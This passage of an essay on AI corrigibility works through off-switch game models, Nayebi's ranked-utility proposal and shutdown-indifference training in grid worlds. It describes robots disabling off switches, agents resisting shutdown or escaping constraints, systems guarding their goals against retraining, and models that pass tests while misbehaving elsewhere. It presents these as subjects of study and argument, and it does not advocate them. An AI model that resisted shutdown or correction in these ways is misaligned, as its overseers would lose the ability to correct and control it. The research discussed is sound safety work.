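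*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result. A robot never disables its off switch when the person is fully rational, but when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty defers too often to be useful. If a decision takes up time that the person values at 1 point, a robot that is 60 per cent sure should still ask. At 99 per cent, it shouldn't, because even perfect advice adds only 0.2 points.

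The robot's uncertainty must also be realistic. Suppose the true chance that an action is good is 60 per cent, but the robot believes it is 99 per cent, and the person errs one time in ten. The robot acts at once, which has a true expected value of −2, whereas deferring would have been worth 4.6. Overconfidence thus reduces the robot's incentive to accept correction when it most needs it.

Designers also have to give the robot the aim of doing what is best for the person, which is much of what they set out to achieve. If a robot's only aim is to collect coins, its uncertainty about what people want doesn't affect what it does.

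### What a request to stop tells the robot

So far, the robot has decided whether to ask the person before hearing anything from them. Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks an agent to stop. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A request may change what an agent prefers, either because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful or because the agent cares about respecting requests.

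In the off-switch game, with the same numbers, a robot that is 90 per cent sure its action is good and treats a request to stop only as evidence will obey a person who errs 10 per cent of the time, but not one who errs 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the first person's request lowers the chance that the action is good to 50 per cent, which makes the action worth −5. The second person's request lowers it only to about 69 per cent, so the action is still worth about 0.8. The threshold is again an error rate of 2/11.

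Thorstad's other reason, respect for requests, doesn't depend on the person making the request being right. That makes it more useful to developers, if they can get a system to respect requests and to keep doing so when a request interferes with its task.

### Ranking obedience above the task

In Nayebi's proposal, the assistant defers to a person regardless of how reliable that person seems. It has five separate utilities, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that a gain on the task can't make up for a failure on any of the other four.

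Weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet his conditions if the value of the task lies between −20 and 20 and an irreversible effect gets the full penalty of −1. The assistant scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. This score has a weight of 83, so the choice changes the total by 2 × 83 = 166. Telling the truth can change the total by at most 84, avoiding irreversible effects by 41, and the task by 40. These add up to 165, so the assistant waits whatever it believes about the action or the person.

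This obedience can lead to worse outcomes. When the action has a 90 per cent chance of being good but the person is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 3.5 and acting at once is worth 7. When the chance is 60 per cent and the person is wrong 90 per cent of the time, deferring is worth −6.6. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people guarantees the other. His proof that the design benefits people assumes a person who always stops the assistant when its action looks worse than shutting down.

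Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents, but only under very restrictive conditions. Let γ be the share of a reward's value that remains when it comes one step later. He requires three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the first four weights. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the total is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, that is, if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1.3 per cent of an immediate one, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that plans a long project.

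The developers also have to train each of the five utilities accurately. Nayebi regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting enough data and testing well. The problem is hard because many rules can fit the same training examples, so an assistant may learn to wait for approval only in situations like those in its training.

### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley's own proposal is an agent that has no preference between stopping early and stopping late, but still prefers to do the task well for any given running time. Thornley hopes such an agent won't make any effort to postpone shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. They rewarded agents for varying how long they ran as well as for collecting coins, and the agents came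 close to the best possible scores on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this can waste much of an agent's ability. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects 50.5 on average, while one that always presses the button to lengthen the game collects 100. Yet both get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because each collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, which Thorstad disputes. Pressing the button can also represent something that developers want an agent to do, such as recharging its battery.

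### Openness to correction is part of a system's structure

Structural determinism applies whether a system accepts correction or resists it. The word "stop" stops a robot only if the robot's structure makes it respond that way, so developers who want a corrigible system have to build or train that response into it. They can overwrite a model's weights whether or not the model would accept the change, but only while they control the computers it runs on.

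*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers what could make a system accept constraints when it is intelligent enough to escape them. The system might value accepting them, but giving it that value would mean solving the alignment problem. Its architecture might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to build such a system that way. Or it might lack the ability to escape, which contradicts the starting assumption. The paper adds that the system might conclude on its own that it should accept correction to keep people's trust. This reason lasts only while the system needs their trust, much as the robot in the off-switch game defers to people only while it needs their judgement.

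Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that corrigibility could be an attractor, because a roughly corrigible system would help its developers find and fix its remaining faults and so become more corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent with almost any fixed goal, but calls corrigibility the strongest available reply to this argument. It restricts its thesis to agents that treat their goal as settled, and reports that no result yet shows which view is right.

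Both may be right about different systems. A system that guards its present goals would try to keep training from changing them, so guarding goals could be an attractor too. Developers would then need to know whether a system is moving towards accepting correction or towards guarding its goals before it is capable enough to resist. They may not be able to tell from good behaviour in ordinary tests, since a model treated for emergent misalignment can pass such tests and still misbehave elsewhere.

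Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, starts from a view of AI much like Jaeger's and reaches a hopeful conclusion about autonomy. He holds that today's simulated agents lack real motivation because they aren't alive. But he denies that agency requires an unconditional drive for self-preservation, and suggests that living systems' openness to change might provide a basis for aligning artificial ones. This is speculative, although organisms do change throughout their lives without losing their organisation. A system could in principle maintain itself and still let others change its goals, as long as those goals aren't part of what it maintains.

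A correctable system must also respond to the right people. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. A developer, the company using the agent and its customers may all have some claim to direct it, and they may disagree. An agent that stops for anyone claiming to be its developer is easy to sabotage, but if it requires proof, it may keep running in an emergency because the real developer can't supply that proof in time.
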